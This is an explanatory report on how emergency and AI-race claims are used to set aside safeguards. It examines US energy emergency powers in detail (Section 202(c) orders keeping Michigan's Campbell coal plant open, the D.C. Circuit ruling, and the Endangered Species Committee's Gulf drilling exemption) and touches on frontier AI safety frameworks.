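# How Claims of Emergency and Rivalry with China Weaken Safety Rules: Energy Emergency Powers and Frontier AI

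## The safety rules at stake and the powers that can suspend them

A safeguard is a rule, review or commitment that limits an activity to prevent harm. Coal plants have to keep their emissions under set limits. Before approving a new mine, a federal agency has to study how the mine would affect the surrounding land and water, a process called environmental review. Several AI companies have promised to test their most capable models for dangerous abilities. Safeguards take time and money, and legislatures have long written exceptions to them for cases where waiting would be worse.

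Since January 2025, the Trump administration has relied heavily on such exceptions in US energy policy. Citing an energy emergency, it has ordered power plants to keep running past their planned closing dates and has shortened environmental reviews. Over the same period, politicians and AI companies have argued that competition with China leaves little room for strict rules on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. The two arguments overlap because AI data centers use a great deal of electricity, and the administration cites their growth as part of the emergency. Energy law has a much longer record than rules on frontier AI, which are only a few years old. It sets written conditions and time limits for emergency action, and courts can check both.

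### Emergency claims and race claims

To claim an emergency is to say that a threat is so near that ordinary rules must be suspended for a time. In October 2024 the US Energy Department issued an emergency order to help the utility Duke Energy through Hurricane Milton. Kranz (2026), in *One year of Trump's "Energy Emergency" in Context and in Court*, counts eight such orders between 2020 and 2024. All of them responded to extreme weather, and each lasted between one and four days. A plant owner, grid operator or transmission company had requested each order and explained why it was necessary. Outsiders could check such claims fairly easily, and the ordinary rules returned once the weather had passed.

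A race claim holds that a rival will gain a decisive advantage unless one moves faster. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes an example from a Senate hearing titled *Winning the AI Race*: the way to beat China is "to outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations." It is hard to say what would end this claim, because it can be made whether China is behind and may catch up or is ahead and must be caught. Race claims can still be true, since some rivals do gain by moving first. But when a safeguard is set aside because of a race claim, there is no obvious date for restoring it.

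In practice, claims of emergency and claims of a race overlap. An official can renew an emergency every year, leaving it as open-ended as a race, or can cite a race as the reason for declaring an emergency.

Securitization theory, which the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out in 1998, explains how such claims work. A speaker presents something as a threat to the survival of a state or a community. If the audience accepts this, the issue leaves ordinary politics, and measures become possible that people would otherwise have refused. In *Securitization and Desecuritization*, Wæver compared saying "security" to making a promise or naming a ship, where saying the words performs the act. An official who says it claims "a special right to use whatever means are necessary". The theory leaves open whether the threat is real, so it cannot settle whether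 a particular exception was justified. Researchers also have no agreed way to tell when an audience has accepted a claim, or which audience counts, according to *'Securitization' revisited*, a review of the research. In 2003, for example, Tony Blair got Parliament's agreement to invade Iraq without persuading the British public.

Treating an issue as a security matter does not always loosen the rules. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares the United States, the EU and China, links the Chinese state's view of AI as a possible threat to social stability with comprehensive regulation. In the American debate, security arguments mostly favor looser rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that once policymakers equate AI leadership with national security, choices that had several legitimate answers become questions of national survival, which makes regulation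 very hard to defend.

### How a national emergency works in US law

US emergency law fits the theory awkwardly, because the president can use many emergency powers without anyone's assent. The Constitution gives the president no express emergency powers. Congress writes them in advance, and most cannot be used until someone declares an emergency. The rationale, as Goitein (2025) explains in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, is that crises arrive without warning and Congress deliberates slowly, so the president gets extra powers until the crisis passes or Congress has had time to act. By 1973 a Senate committee had counted some 470 such provisions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergency Powers* (2021). In 1976 Congress passed the National Emergencies Act to impose a common procedure.

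The president first declares a national emergency, then immediately sends the proclamation to Congress and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The Act does not define an emergency or require any findings of fact. The Congressional Research Service describes an emergency as usually sudden, unforeseen, of unknown duration, and dangerous to life and well-being, but a president can lawfully declare one without showing any of these features.

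An emergency declaration gives the government no powers by itself. The powers come from other statutes, and the president must name the ones under which the government will act. The Brennan Center's *A Guide to Emergency Powers and Their Use* (2018, since updated) lists 150 of these powers. A president's declaration may make 137 of them available, and the other 13 need a declaration by Congress.

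Each of these statutes has its own trigger, the condition that must exist before anyone may use the power. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) counts nearly 100 with no meaningful condition beyond the declaration. Others require much more, as examples from the Brennan Center and an early 2025 Columbia Law School analysis show.

| Power | Trigger |
|---|---|
| Suspend the rules on storing, testing and disposing of chemical and biological weapons | A declared war or national emergency, and nothing else |
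| Back loans under the Defense Production Act without the usual findings about national defense | A declared national emergency, and nothing else |
| Build military projects that Congress has not authorized | A declared emergency that requires the use of the armed forces, and projects necessary to support that use |
| Suspend some air pollution requirements for a fuel-burning plant | An application from the owner, public notice and a chance for a hearing, a petition from the governor, and a presidential finding of a severe energy emergency |
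| Order power plants to run, under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act | No presidential declaration; the Energy Secretary must find an emergency, such as a sudden rise in demand or a shortage of electricity |

The last row matters most for coal plants. A president's declaration is neither necessary for a section 202(c) order nor enough to justify one.

Under the National Emergencies Act, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president publishes a notice of continuation in the 90 days before the anniversary. The Act, as reprinted in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Statutory Legislative Procedures*, also requires each chamber of Congress to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending the emergency. The president can veto a resolution to end an emergency, and only one of 16 such resolutions had become law by February 2025, according to Greene's *National Emergencies Act*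 (2025).

Courts have been more willing to rule on what an emergency power covers than on whether the emergency exists. On February 20, 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that presidents mostly use for sanctions, does not authorize tariffs. *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs* (Hickey, 2026) reports that President Trump had declared emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, but those declarations could not extend the statute to tariffs. On whether an emergency exists, Columbia Law School's analysis cites a challenge to the emergency that Trump declared at the Mexican border in his first term, which Judge Trevor McFadden dismissed because the National Emergencies Act offers no standard for judging a president's motives. But the analysis suggests that a court may be willing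 to look at the facts when a statute requires an agency to find the emergency for itself and the agency simply cites the president's order.

### The energy emergency of January 2025

Trump declared a national energy emergency on January 20, 2025, the first day of his second term. The White House's *Executive Order 14156* (2025) cites high prices, an unreliable grid, hostile foreign actors who exploit American dependence on foreign energy, and the policies of the Biden administration and some states. It also predicts that the situation will "dramatically deteriorate in the near future" because of the energy needed "to power the next generation of technology", and says that the country's place at the forefront of innovation depends on a reliable supply. The order does not mention AI or data centers by name, but it uses this forecast and a claim about the technology race to justify immediate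 emergency action.

The order tells agencies to look for any lawful emergency authority that could speed up the production, transport, refining or generation of energy. It specifically names some, including emergency permits under the Clean Water Act, emergency consultation under the Endangered Species Act, and the military construction power. Columbia Law School's analysis found that each authority the order names has its own criteria. According to the analysis, use of the military construction power would be unlikely to survive a challenge, because nothing suggests that an energy shortage requires the armed forces.

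The definition of "energy" near the end of the order covers oil, natural gas, coal, uranium, biofuels, geothermal heat, flowing water and critical minerals, but not wind, solar power or electricity storage. The order describes an "intermittent" supply as a problem, which suggests that the administration left out wind and solar because their output varies with the weather. That reason does not explain the omission of storage, because batteries are used largely to even out an intermittent supply, and an administration worried about shortages would have good reason to want more of them.

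Supporters and critics of the declaration disagree about whether there is an energy shortage. In March 2026, West Virginia and 16 other states argued for the declaration before a federal court in Washington State. Their *Motion for Leave to File Amici Curiae Brief* (2026) accepts that US energy production is at a record high but argues that demand is growing faster. PJM, the country's largest grid operator, had tripled its forecast of growth over the next decade, and utilities had nearly doubled their estimates of the extra power they would need by 2028. Average residential electricity prices rose 6 percent in 2025. Kranz replies that the order describes conditions that built up over years and problems that may or may not arrive, which can justify a change of policy but do not amount to an emergency. The two positions are closer than they sound, because the states' figures are good evidence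 that supply is tightening, but most of them concern a period of three to ten years, which is long enough for Congress to legislate.

In January 2026 Trump extended the emergency for another year. The White House notice, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Energy* (2026), largely repeats the original reasons and again warns of "stalling technological innovation".

### Who ordinarily decides whether there is enough electricity

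A region has resource adequacy when it has enough generating capacity to meet expected demand, with a margin for failures. A common planning target is a shortage on no more than one day in ten years. No single body is in charge of meeting this target.

The states have the largest role. In much of the country, a utility forecasts demand years ahead and proposes which plants to build and which to close. A state commission then approves or rejects the plan and the rates that pay for it. Other states have broken up their utility monopolies, and power plant owners there mostly make these decisions themselves, based on what they can earn.

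In much of the country, regional grid operators such as PJM in the mid-Atlantic and MISO in the Midwest run the wholesale electricity markets and tell plants when to generate. When an owner wants to close a plant, they also study whether the grid would stay reliable without it. PJM also holds auctions that pay owners in advance for promising that their plants will be available.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales of electricity, and approves the grid operators' market rules. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), a nonprofit supervised by FERC, writes technical standards that grid companies must follow and publishes regular assessments of which regions could run short of power. The law that gives FERC and NERC authority over reliability does not let them order anyone to build a power plant. By the time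 a coal plant reaches its closing date, several institutions with engineers on staff have usually had a chance to object, but Section 202(c) allows the Energy Department to overrule all of them temporarily.

### The safeguards on frontier AI

Frontier AI has no counterpart to this machinery. Its safeguards come in three kinds, all of them recent.

Company safety frameworks are published policies in which a developer states which dangers it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first major one in 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. A company can loosen its own framework by publishing a new version, without an emergency declaration or any other trigger.

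State and national laws turn some of these promises into legal duties. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents. South Korean law requires risk assessments for systems trained with very large amounts of computing power.

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. It does not apply to AI systems built or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.

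## What counts as an emergency: the orders that keep coal plants open

Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which dates from 1935, applies during any war in which the United States is engaged, or whenever the Energy Secretary determines that "an emergency exists". The emergency must come from a sudden increase in demand for electricity, a shortage of electricity, of facilities to generate or transmit it, or of fuel or water for power plants, or "other causes". The secretary may then require "temporary connections of facilities" and whatever generation or transmission will, in the secretary's judgment, best meet the emergency and serve the public interest. The secretary can issue an order without a request, notice or a hearing.

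Congress did not define "emergency", and most of the dispute since 2025 is about what that word means. A shortage of facilities could mean that a storm has just knocked out half the plants in a state, or that a region will have too few plants in 2030.

### The Potomac River plant and the limits of 2015

For seventy years the section also gave no guidance on orders to run a plant that conflicted with pollution law. This conflict arose in 2005 at the Potomac River coal plant in Alexandria, Virginia, across the river from Washington. Its owner, Mirant, shut it down that August after Virginia regulators objected to its air pollution. The District of Columbia's utility commission was worried about the capital's power supply and asked the Energy Department to step in. The department found that losing the plant would probably cause outages, and ordered Mirant to run it. The orders lasted 558 days,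 according to *The President and the Power Grid*, by the law professors Klass and Owen. During that time, obeying them could cause Mirant to break pollution rules, and nothing in section 202(c) protected the company if it did.

Congress dealt with this conflict in 2015. When an order may conflict with environmental law, the department must now limit it to the hours necessary to meet the emergency. It must also keep the order consistent with environmental rules "to the maximum extent practicable" and minimize environmental harm. An owner who breaks a pollution rule by obeying the order is no longer liable for the violation. Such an order lasts at most 90 days, but the department can renew it for up to 90 days at a time after consulting the federal agency with expertise in the environmental interest at stake. Congress set no limit on the number of renewals.

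### Ninety years of use

Congress wrote section 202(c) with the First World War in mind. Wartime demand had exhausted the power supply around Niagara Falls, Buffalo and Pittsburgh while generators elsewhere stood idle, because few lines connected one utility to another. In 1935 a Senate committee described the new power as temporary and "designed to avoid a repetition of the conditions during the last war". The committee also mentioned drought as a possible cause of a crisis.

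The Federal Power Commission, which held the power until 1977, used it 22 times during the Second World War, according to Klass and Owen. On one day in June 1941 it issued ten orders for the Southeast, where defense industries needed more electricity than the region could supply during a drought. Most of these orders connected neighboring utilities so that they could share electricity.

Between 1944 and 1977 the commission issued only seven more orders, but some lasted for years. The Energy Department now relies on one from 1947, when supply in the Pacific Northwest was adequate but the commission allowed new connections there to prevent a shortage it expected. Those connections stayed in place for eight years. The department is therefore right that officials have used this authority before a shortage began, and for long periods. But letting two utilities share electricity takes little away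 from either, and none of these early orders kept open a plant that its owner and its state had decided to close.

The commission also refused to use the power during the oil embargo of the 1970s, preferring a voluntary program. A utility sued, and in 1978 the federal appeals court in Washington sided with the commission in *Richmond Power and Light v. FERC*. The court called dependence on foreign oil a "continuing" emergency, whereas section 202(c) "speaks of 'temporary' emergencies, epitomized by wartime disturbances". The Energy Department reads the case as showing only that the commission was free not to act. That is a fair reading of the outcome, since upholding an agency's refusal to use a power does not mean the agency could never have used it. But the court's language about temporary emergencies is hard to reconcile with treating a shortage that builds over five years as an emergency.

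The Energy Department inherited section 202(c) in 1977 and in 1981 wrote regulations for it that both sides now quote. The regulations define an emergency as an "unexpected inadequate supply of electric energy" and give breakdowns and bad weather as examples. They also provide that long periods of insufficient supply caused by poor planning or a failure to build "can result in an emergency". In the accompanying notice, the department warned that a utility could seek help during an unexpected shortage but "must solve long-term problems itself".

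The department then issued no orders for almost twenty years. In December 2000, idle plants, low water and a volatile market left California short of electricity, and the department ordered suppliers to send power when the state's grid operator asked for it. The crisis continued into 2001. Later orders followed the Northeast blackout of 2003 and several hurricanes. Klass and Owen list ten orders from 2020 to 2024, all of which followed a request and extreme weather. Most lasted about a week or less, but one for a California heat wave ran for 60 days and one after Hurricane Laura ran for 46. Kranz counts only eight orders, each lasting one to four days.

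The closest precedent for the orders of 2025 comes from Yorktown, Virginia. In 2017 the grid operator PJM asked to keep two coal units there running past their planned closure, although they did not meet federal mercury limits. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Power Act* explains that a new transmission line was still under construction. The department renewed the permission repeatedly, for a total of 630 days. Although the orders lasted a long time, PJM had requested them, and it was clear that they would be unnecessary once the line was finished.

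### The Campbell plant

The J.H. Campbell plant, near the shore of Lake Michigan, is 63 years old and can generate about 1,500 megawatts. Its owner, the utility Consumers Energy, spent several years arranging to close it. The company bought a 1,200-megawatt gas plant, agreed to run units at two other plants for longer, and invested in renewable energy. Michigan's utility commission and MISO, the regional grid operator, both approved the plan. They found that the replacements would more than make up for the lost generation and produce cheaper and cleaner power, according to the D.C. Circuit's *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026). The company expected to save its customers about $600 million by 2040. The plant was due to close on May 31, 2025.

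On May 23, Energy Secretary Chris Wright ordered MISO and Consumers Energy to keep the plant available for another 90 days, though neither had asked for this. Klass and Owen found that the department had never before issued a section 202(c) order on its own initiative. Consumers Energy had to rehire workers and buy coal at inflated prices, starting on a holiday weekend.

The department's reasons for the first order mostly concerned the coming summer. It cited a warning from NERC, which sets reliability standards, that the MISO region was at "elevated risk" of running low on reserves when demand was high or output low. It noted that 1,575 megawatts of gas and coal capacity had closed in the region since the previous summer. It also named two closed nuclear plants in Michigan, Palisades and Big Rock Point, the second of which shut down in 1997.

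The Department of Energy renewed the order on August 20, after most of the summer had passed. Its *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026), a reply to the renewal's opponents, gives the additional reasons. Campbell had run at 61 percent of its capacity in June, during a heat wave. MISO had issued alerts about grid conditions on at least 40 of the 69 days to August 18. The department also saw "a potential longer term resource adequacy emergency". It cited a survey by MISO and the region's states that projected a possible surplus for summer 2026, followed by a deficit of 1.4 gigawatts in 2027, growing to 8.2 gigawatts by 2030.

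Further orders came in November 2025 and in February, May and August 2026. The stated reason for the seventh, which covers November 15, 2026, to February 12, 2027, is winter weather. The Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Keeps Critical, Coal-Fired Generation Operational Ahead of Winter* (2026) cites as its main evidence a federal report on the cold weather of early 2026, including Winter Storm Fern. It adds that the emergency conditions behind the original order "persist".

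The reasons given can change with the seasons in good faith, because a grid has different weak points in July and January. MISO itself had asked to set capacity requirements for each season because the risk was no longer confined to summer. But if the danger returns every season, planning for it is the job of utilities and state commissions, and they had planned for this one.

### From one plant to a policy

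Six weeks before the first Campbell order, President Trump had told the department to "streamline, systemize, and expedite" its use of section 202(c). A week after the Campbell order, the department ordered two oil and gas units at Eddystone, Pennsylvania, to stay open. In December 2025 it added coal units at Centralia in Washington State, Schahfer and Culley in Indiana, and Craig in Colorado. It added a coal unit in Florida in June 2026.

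POWER's *DOE Has Issued More Than 40 Section 202(c) Emergency Orders* divides the orders and extensions since May 2025 into two groups. Some delay a plant's closure, and others let plants briefly exceed their usual limits while the grid is under severe stress. In June 2025, for example, Duke Energy asked for permission to exceed its emissions limits in the Carolinas, and the order lasted 42 hours. Orders in this second group resemble those issued by earlier administrations.

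The delayed closures are part of a deliberate program. Wright announced in January 2026 that he planned to prevent as many coal plant closures as possible over the next three years. During Trump's first term, the department had considered using section 202(c) for struggling coal and nuclear plants but doubted that the law allowed it.

### What keeping Campbell open has cost

Published figures for the cost of the Campbell orders range from $43 million to more than $300 million. They cover different periods and do not all measure the same thing.

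| Figure | Period | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| $53 million | First order, May to August 2025 | The owner's net cost, after subtracting income from selling the plant's power |
| $135 million | May 23 to December 31, 2025 | The owner's net cost, worked out in the same way |
| Up to $180 million | To March 2026 | The bill that customers across the Midwest may have to pay |
| $43 million | To May 2026 | "Net costs", as the owner's lawyer described them in court |
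| More than $300 million | To November 2026 | What the owner says it has spent to keep the plant open |

The first two figures come from Consumers Energy, and both work out to roughly $600,000 a day. Earthjustice, an environmental law group on the other side of the case, attributes the same rate to the company. The third figure, from *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* (Danis, 2026), is close to that rate.

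Inside Climate News reports that the lawyer gave his figure at the court hearing in May 2026, and that the order's opponents estimated much higher costs. His figure doesn't fit the others, because it is lower than the company's own figure for the first 90 days. Either the plant had earned a great deal after those 90 days, or the lawyer was subtracting something that the earlier totals left in. Winter may be part of the explanation, because a coal plant earns most when cold weather pushes up power prices.

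The largest figure, from *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (Walton, 2026), is for spending, which may include money the company has earned back. But a net cost of $600,000 a day would have reached about $320 million by then, so spending and net cost may not be far apart. The $135 million loss to the end of 2025 is the most clearly defined figure. None of the five figures includes the harm from the plant's pollution or the benefit of any help it gave in preventing blackouts.

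Consumers Energy does not expect to bear these costs. It joined the court case to protect its right to recover them from electricity customers, and federal regulators are deciding how to divide the costs. Danis, whose institute filed a brief against the order, points out that customers will have to pay even if the courts overturn it.

### The Energy Department's case

The department's legal argument starts with the wording of section 202(c). The section lets the secretary act whenever the secretary "determines" that an emergency exists, lists a shortage of generating facilities as one of the causes, and never uses the word "imminent". It also expressly allows the secretary to act without a request, so in the department's view it makes no difference that neither the utility nor MISO wanted the order. The Federal Power Act leaves control of power plants to the states "except as specifically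 provided", and the department treats section 202(c) as one of the exceptions. The department also cites a 1979 case in which another appeals court largely let the federal commodities regulator decide when wheat trading had become an emergency.

A practical argument supports this reading. Power plants take years to build, so an order issued just before a blackout could do little to prevent it. Closing a plant is also hard to reverse. The Department of Energy argued that if Campbell had closed on schedule, it "would have never been available" in any later crisis. Delaying a closure by ninety days costs tens of millions of dollars, while a long blackout in a heat wave or a cold spell can kill people. An official who is unsure whether a region has enough power therefore has good reason to keep an old plant open for one more season while someone checks.

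People outside the department also worried about supply. Jennifer Curran, a senior MISO executive, testified to Congress in March 2025 that coal and gas plants were closing so quickly that suitable replacements might not keep up. She also described unexpected demand from AI data centers. MISO was trying to bring new plants online, but the department judged that these efforts were unlikely to add capacity within the next few years, partly because of shortages of grid equipment.

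The department also took steps to limit side effects. It told MISO to run Campbell using economic dispatch, which means running the cheapest available plants first. It also barred Campbell from counting as capacity in MISO's auctions, because an extra 1,500 megawatts could have lowered the prices that encourage companies to build new plants.

Since then, Wright has credited plants such as Campbell with having "prevented blackouts and likely saved lives", and the department has reported that coal plants due to close helped keep the power on when demand peaked.

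### What the grid operator and NERC found

The department's own sources support a weaker conclusion than the one it drew. MISO holds an auction to make sure the region has enough capacity for the coming year. The department quoted a finding from the 2025 auction that new plants had not made up for closures and other losses, but it acknowledged that the results also showed the region had enough capacity for the year. After the first Campbell order, MISO again confirmed that it had enough supplies for the next year.

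NERC's warning was similarly qualified. "Elevated" is the middle of its three risk levels and means that a region could run short of operating reserves, the spare capacity that covers sudden failures, if conditions are worse than normal. Even then, operators have other measures to take before they cut anyone off. NERC reached this finding even after allowing for the gas plant that Consumers Energy had bought, so the risk was real. The same risk existed in other summers, though, and MISO manages it with the kind of alerts that the department cited. Minnesota and Illinois, which joined Michigan in court, described those alerts as common.

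The survey of future supply is better evidence of a serious problem, but it projected deficits from 2027 onward, so several institutions had time to respond. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, and the MIT economists Paul Joskow and Richard Schmalensee filed one of the briefs against the order, arguing that it was unnecessary (Olson, Sercy and Norris, 2026, *Niskanen Center files amicus brief in federal suit over DOE's intervention*).

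The claim about prevented blackouts is harder to judge. Campbell generated about 664,000 megawatt-hours in June 2025, which shows that MISO had a use for it. To show that it prevented a blackout, one would have to know whether the other sources available to MISO would have been enough at the tightest hour. Campbell's output is even less informative because, under economic dispatch, the plant also runs when power is plentiful and coal is cheap. A better test would compare the region's spare capacity in the worst hours of Winter Storm Fern with the output of the plants under orders. If the spare capacity was smaller, the department would have a strong case, at least for that storm.

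### Michigan v. Department of Energy

Michigan, Illinois, Minnesota and environmental organizations challenged the first Campbell order in the D.C. Circuit. Three judges heard the case in May 2026 and ruled against the department on September 11. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote the opinion, interpreting section 202(c) based on its text, its place in the Federal Power Act, and the history of who regulates power plants.

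The court held, based on the statute's text, that an emergency is an identified risk of a substantial shortfall that calls for immediate action. The department does not have to wait for a blackout, or prove that one is imminent, before it acts.

The court then looked at the two provisions just before section 202(c). Section 202(a) encourages utilities to coordinate voluntarily, which they now do through regional grid operators such as MISO. Section 202(b) allows federal regulators to order a connection or a sale of power, but only when a state or utility asks. Section 202(c) is the only one of the three that lets a federal official compel action without a request. The court took this sequence as a strong sign that Congress meant section 202(c) as a last resort.

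History supported the same conclusion. States have decided for almost a century which power plants to build and close, and federal officials had used section 202(c) for short crises such as wars and extreme weather. The department's interpretation would let it choose its preferred power sources in any state and skip the procedures that state planners must follow. The court wrote that this interpretation also "invites frequent federal interventions that are unsupported by the statute", as quoted in *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep* (Howland, 2026).

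The court derived a two-part test from this. There must be a risk of substantial harm from inadequate supply, and the risk must call for immediate action "by DOE in particular, as opposed to by the states". The circumstances listed in the department's order did not meet this test, because even on the department's account the states could deal with the problem. The judges therefore did not have to decide whose forecasts were better.

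The second part of the test is easier to attack. The wording of section 202(c) does not require the secretary to show that states cannot act, and the order of three subsections is fairly weak evidence that Congress wanted such a rule. The argument from history is stronger. If a forecast shortage were enough, the secretary could overrule state decisions about power plants almost anywhere, at almost any time, and it would be odd for Congress to have hidden such a large power in a provision about emergencies.

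West Virginia led a group of states that asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the judges had limited the department's powers "at a hard moment for the grid", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*. The department also sought to overturn the ruling. Meanwhile, on November 13, it issued the seventh Campbell order, with an announcement that does not mention the court. It could argue that the ruling concerned only the order of May 2025, which had expired more than a year before the judges ruled. Opponents must challenge each new order separately, after first asking the department to reconsider it. The department did not fully reply to objections against the August 2025 order until January 2026, two months after that order had expired.

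The D.C. Circuit rejected the department's attempt to undo the ruling, as Howland (2026) reported in *DC Circuit rejects DOE bid to overturn Campbell coal plant decision* on December 8. The judges' interpretation therefore stands unless the Supreme Court takes up the case. Environmental groups were already considering how to challenge the seventh order.

### Five questions to ask of an emergency claim

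The dispute over Campbell suggests five questions that apply to emergency claims in general.

1. **Is the threat near?** The answer depends on how long a response takes. A shortage in 2030 may require someone to start building a power plant today. It does not follow that anyone has to suspend the ordinary rules today, because there is still time to use them. NERC's warning about the summer of 2025 came closer to describing a near threat than the forecasts for later years did.

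2. **Must this actor act?** A request from the people who run the system is good evidence that they cannot cope alone. PJM made one at Yorktown, and the capital's utility commission made one in 2005. The lack of a request does not settle the matter, because local regulators can miss a danger or ignore it. But someone who overrules them should be able to name what they missed. Michigan's commission and MISO had studied what would happen when Campbell closed, and the department relied largely on MISO's own data.

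3. **Does the measure fit the threat?** Campbell could at least generate electricity. The Craig unit in Colorado was broken when the department ordered it to stay available, and the owner of one of the Indiana units warned that it would need tens of millions of dollars in repairs and upgrades. By April 2026 three of the coal units under orders had not run at all, according to news reports that Klass and Owen cite. The department's position is that section 202(c) does not require it to compare alternatives before it acts. That is reasonable in the first days of a crisis, but much less so by the seventh order.

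4. **Is there an end point?** At Yorktown it was a finished transmission line. At Campbell, the department has described its action as preserving reliability until new plants can come online, without naming how much new capacity would be enough. When the seventh order expires in February 2027, the Campbell orders will have lasted 630 days, exactly as long as the ones at Yorktown. The argument for keeping an old plant while someone checks the supply also gets weaker with each renewal, since there has been more time to check.

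5. **Does the claimant's other conduct match the claim?** The Trump administration, which had already left wind, solar and storage out of its energy emergency, also told agencies to stop issuing permits for wind and solar projects while it was ordering coal plants to stay open. Wright also announced his plan to stop coal closures in general, before anyone could know which regions would be short of power when those plants were due to close. Officials with a favorite fuel can still be right about a shortage, so this does not prove that the emergency was false. It does mean that their word should count for less, and that evidence from NERC and the grid operators should count for more.

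## Exemptions from environmental law on grounds of national security

The Energy Secretary must find an emergency to use section 202(c), and the D.C. Circuit has now ruled on what counts as one. Some environmental laws instead let officials grant an exemption if they make a national security finding, a formal determination that national security requires the exemption. Congress usually leaves "national security" undefined. In 2025 and 2026, the Trump administration became the first to use two of these powers, one in the Clean Air Act and one in the Endangered Species Act. Over the same period, the Interior Department relied on the energy emergency to finish environmental reviews within weeks, when the ordinary limit is one or two years.

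### Oil drilling and the Endangered Species Act

The Endangered Species Act requires a federal agency to make sure, before it approves or funds a project, that the project is not likely to jeopardize the survival of a protected species. The agency consults government biologists (for most ocean animals, those at the National Marine Fisheries Service). If the biologists find that the project is likely to jeopardize a species, they must look for alternatives that would let the project go ahead without doing so.

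In 1978 the Supreme Court stopped construction of a dam in Tennessee to save a small fish called the snail darter. Congress responded by creating the Endangered Species Committee, which can exempt a project from the Endangered Species Act even if a species may die out as a result. Critics nicknamed it the "God Squad". Six senior federal officials have one vote each, and representatives of the affected states share a seventh. An exemption ordinarily requires five votes, after a public hearing and a report on the alternatives. The committee must also order measures to limit the damage.

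The committee has rarely used this power. *When National Security Meets Endangered Species* (Kranz, 2026) counts three final decisions before 2026. In 1979 the committee voted unanimously to deny an exemption for the Tennessee dam and to grant one for another dam, which threatened whooping cranes. In 1992 it exempted 13 timber sales in Oregon forests where the northern spotted owl lived, but the government dropped the sales after environmental groups sued.

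Under a separate national security clause, the committee "shall grant an exemption" for a federal action once the Secretary of Defense decides that national security requires it. The members have no choice, so the secretary effectively makes the decision. The clause does not require the secretary to consider alternatives or weigh the harm to the species. It is unclear how much of the ordinary procedure still applies. In a passage Kranz quotes, the Congressional Research Service interprets the law to mean that the committee would still have to meet, receive a report and vote, even though the result would be certain.

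On March 13, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth notified Interior Secretary Doug Burgum, the committee's chair, that national security required an exemption for oil and gas drilling in the Gulf of Mexico. The Interior Department published a short notice of a meeting three days later. On March 31, 18 days after Hegseth's letter, the committee met for the first time since 1992 and voted unanimously for the exemption. In the timber case, the notices and public hearings had taken more than seven months. *Endangered Species Act ‘God Squad’ Exempts Offshore Oil and Gas Operations*, a client note from the law firm Beveridge & Diamond, explains that the exemption covers all Gulf exploration and development under the Interior Department's offshore program.

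In 2025 the National Marine Fisheries Service had already concluded that this program was likely to jeopardize the Rice's whale, which lives only in the Gulf and has a population of about 50. The same analysis found likely harm to other whales, sea turtles and Gulf sturgeon from causes such as ship strikes and oil spills, according to *Panel last convened during Timber Wars exempts Gulf oil drilling* (Brown, 2026). The service also proposed measures against ship strikes that it believed would let drilling continue without wiping out the whale.

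### Had the Act held back any oil?

The committee met during the American war with Iran. Iran was trying to block shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, the world's busiest oil route, and on the day of the vote the average U.S. gasoline price passed $4 a gallon for the first time since 2022. The Gulf of Mexico produces about two million barrels of oil a day, almost 15 percent of the country's crude. The government would have had good reason to worry if a court had halted a large part of that production during the war.

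Hegseth based his finding on lawsuits by environmental groups, not on any such halt. He argued that the lawsuits had caused uncertainty that threatened military operations and readiness, according to Harvard EELP's *When National Security Meets Endangered Species* (2026), an update to Kranz's paper. A trade association for offshore companies likewise complained of "serial litigation". Andrew Bowman, president of the conservation group Defenders of Wildlife, replied that the Act "has not slowed an iota of oil from being extracted from the Gulf".

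Both sides can cite recent events. In August 2024 a federal judge in Maryland ruled that the fisheries service's previous analysis of Gulf drilling was unlawful and set a date for it to lapse. Oil companies warned that permits could stop, but the judge postponed the date, the service finished its new analysis in time, and production continued. A lawsuit under the Act could disrupt drilling in principle, but the one that came closest did not. In mid-March 2026, before the exemption, the administration also approved a $5 billion deepwater project by BP.

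The exemption is also poorly suited to the war. New deepwater fields take years to produce oil, so easier approvals could do little about a price spike in March 2026. The national security clause sets no end date, and the committee's ordinary exemptions are permanent, so this one could long outlast the fighting. If Hegseth feared that a court might shut down existing wells, he could have requested an exemption for only those wells, lasting until the war ended.

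Environmental groups sue to make agencies obey the Act, and Hegseth treated the resulting uncertainty as the threat to national security. Any industry that the military depends on could make the same argument about any law that private groups can enforce in court.

Opponents can challenge the committee's decisions directly in a federal appeals court, which can overturn a decision that is arbitrary or contrary to law. This review is of limited help because the committee had no discretion to misuse, so opponents need the court to examine the secretary's finding. No court had reviewed a finding under this clause before 2026. The only earlier challenge to make much progress, over the timber sales, concerned procedure. The Ninth Circuit ordered a hearing into whether the White House had privately contacted committee members, because secret discussions would defeat the public's right to attend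 meetings and see the records.

Environmental groups failed to stop the March meeting, but within days of the vote they filed challenges to the exemption itself. Other plaintiffs had already sued in Maryland, arguing that the 2025 analysis understated the harm from drilling. On June 25, 2026, the court dismissed that suit as moot because of the exemption (Farah, 2026, *Court dismisses lawsuit over Gulf oil and gas analysis*). The ruling did not resolve the scientific dispute, according to Jones (2026) in *Gulf Energy Development Ruling Raises Risks*. It also did not affect the direct challenges to the exemption, which are now the way to test Hegseth's finding.

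### Toxic air pollution and the president's two conditions

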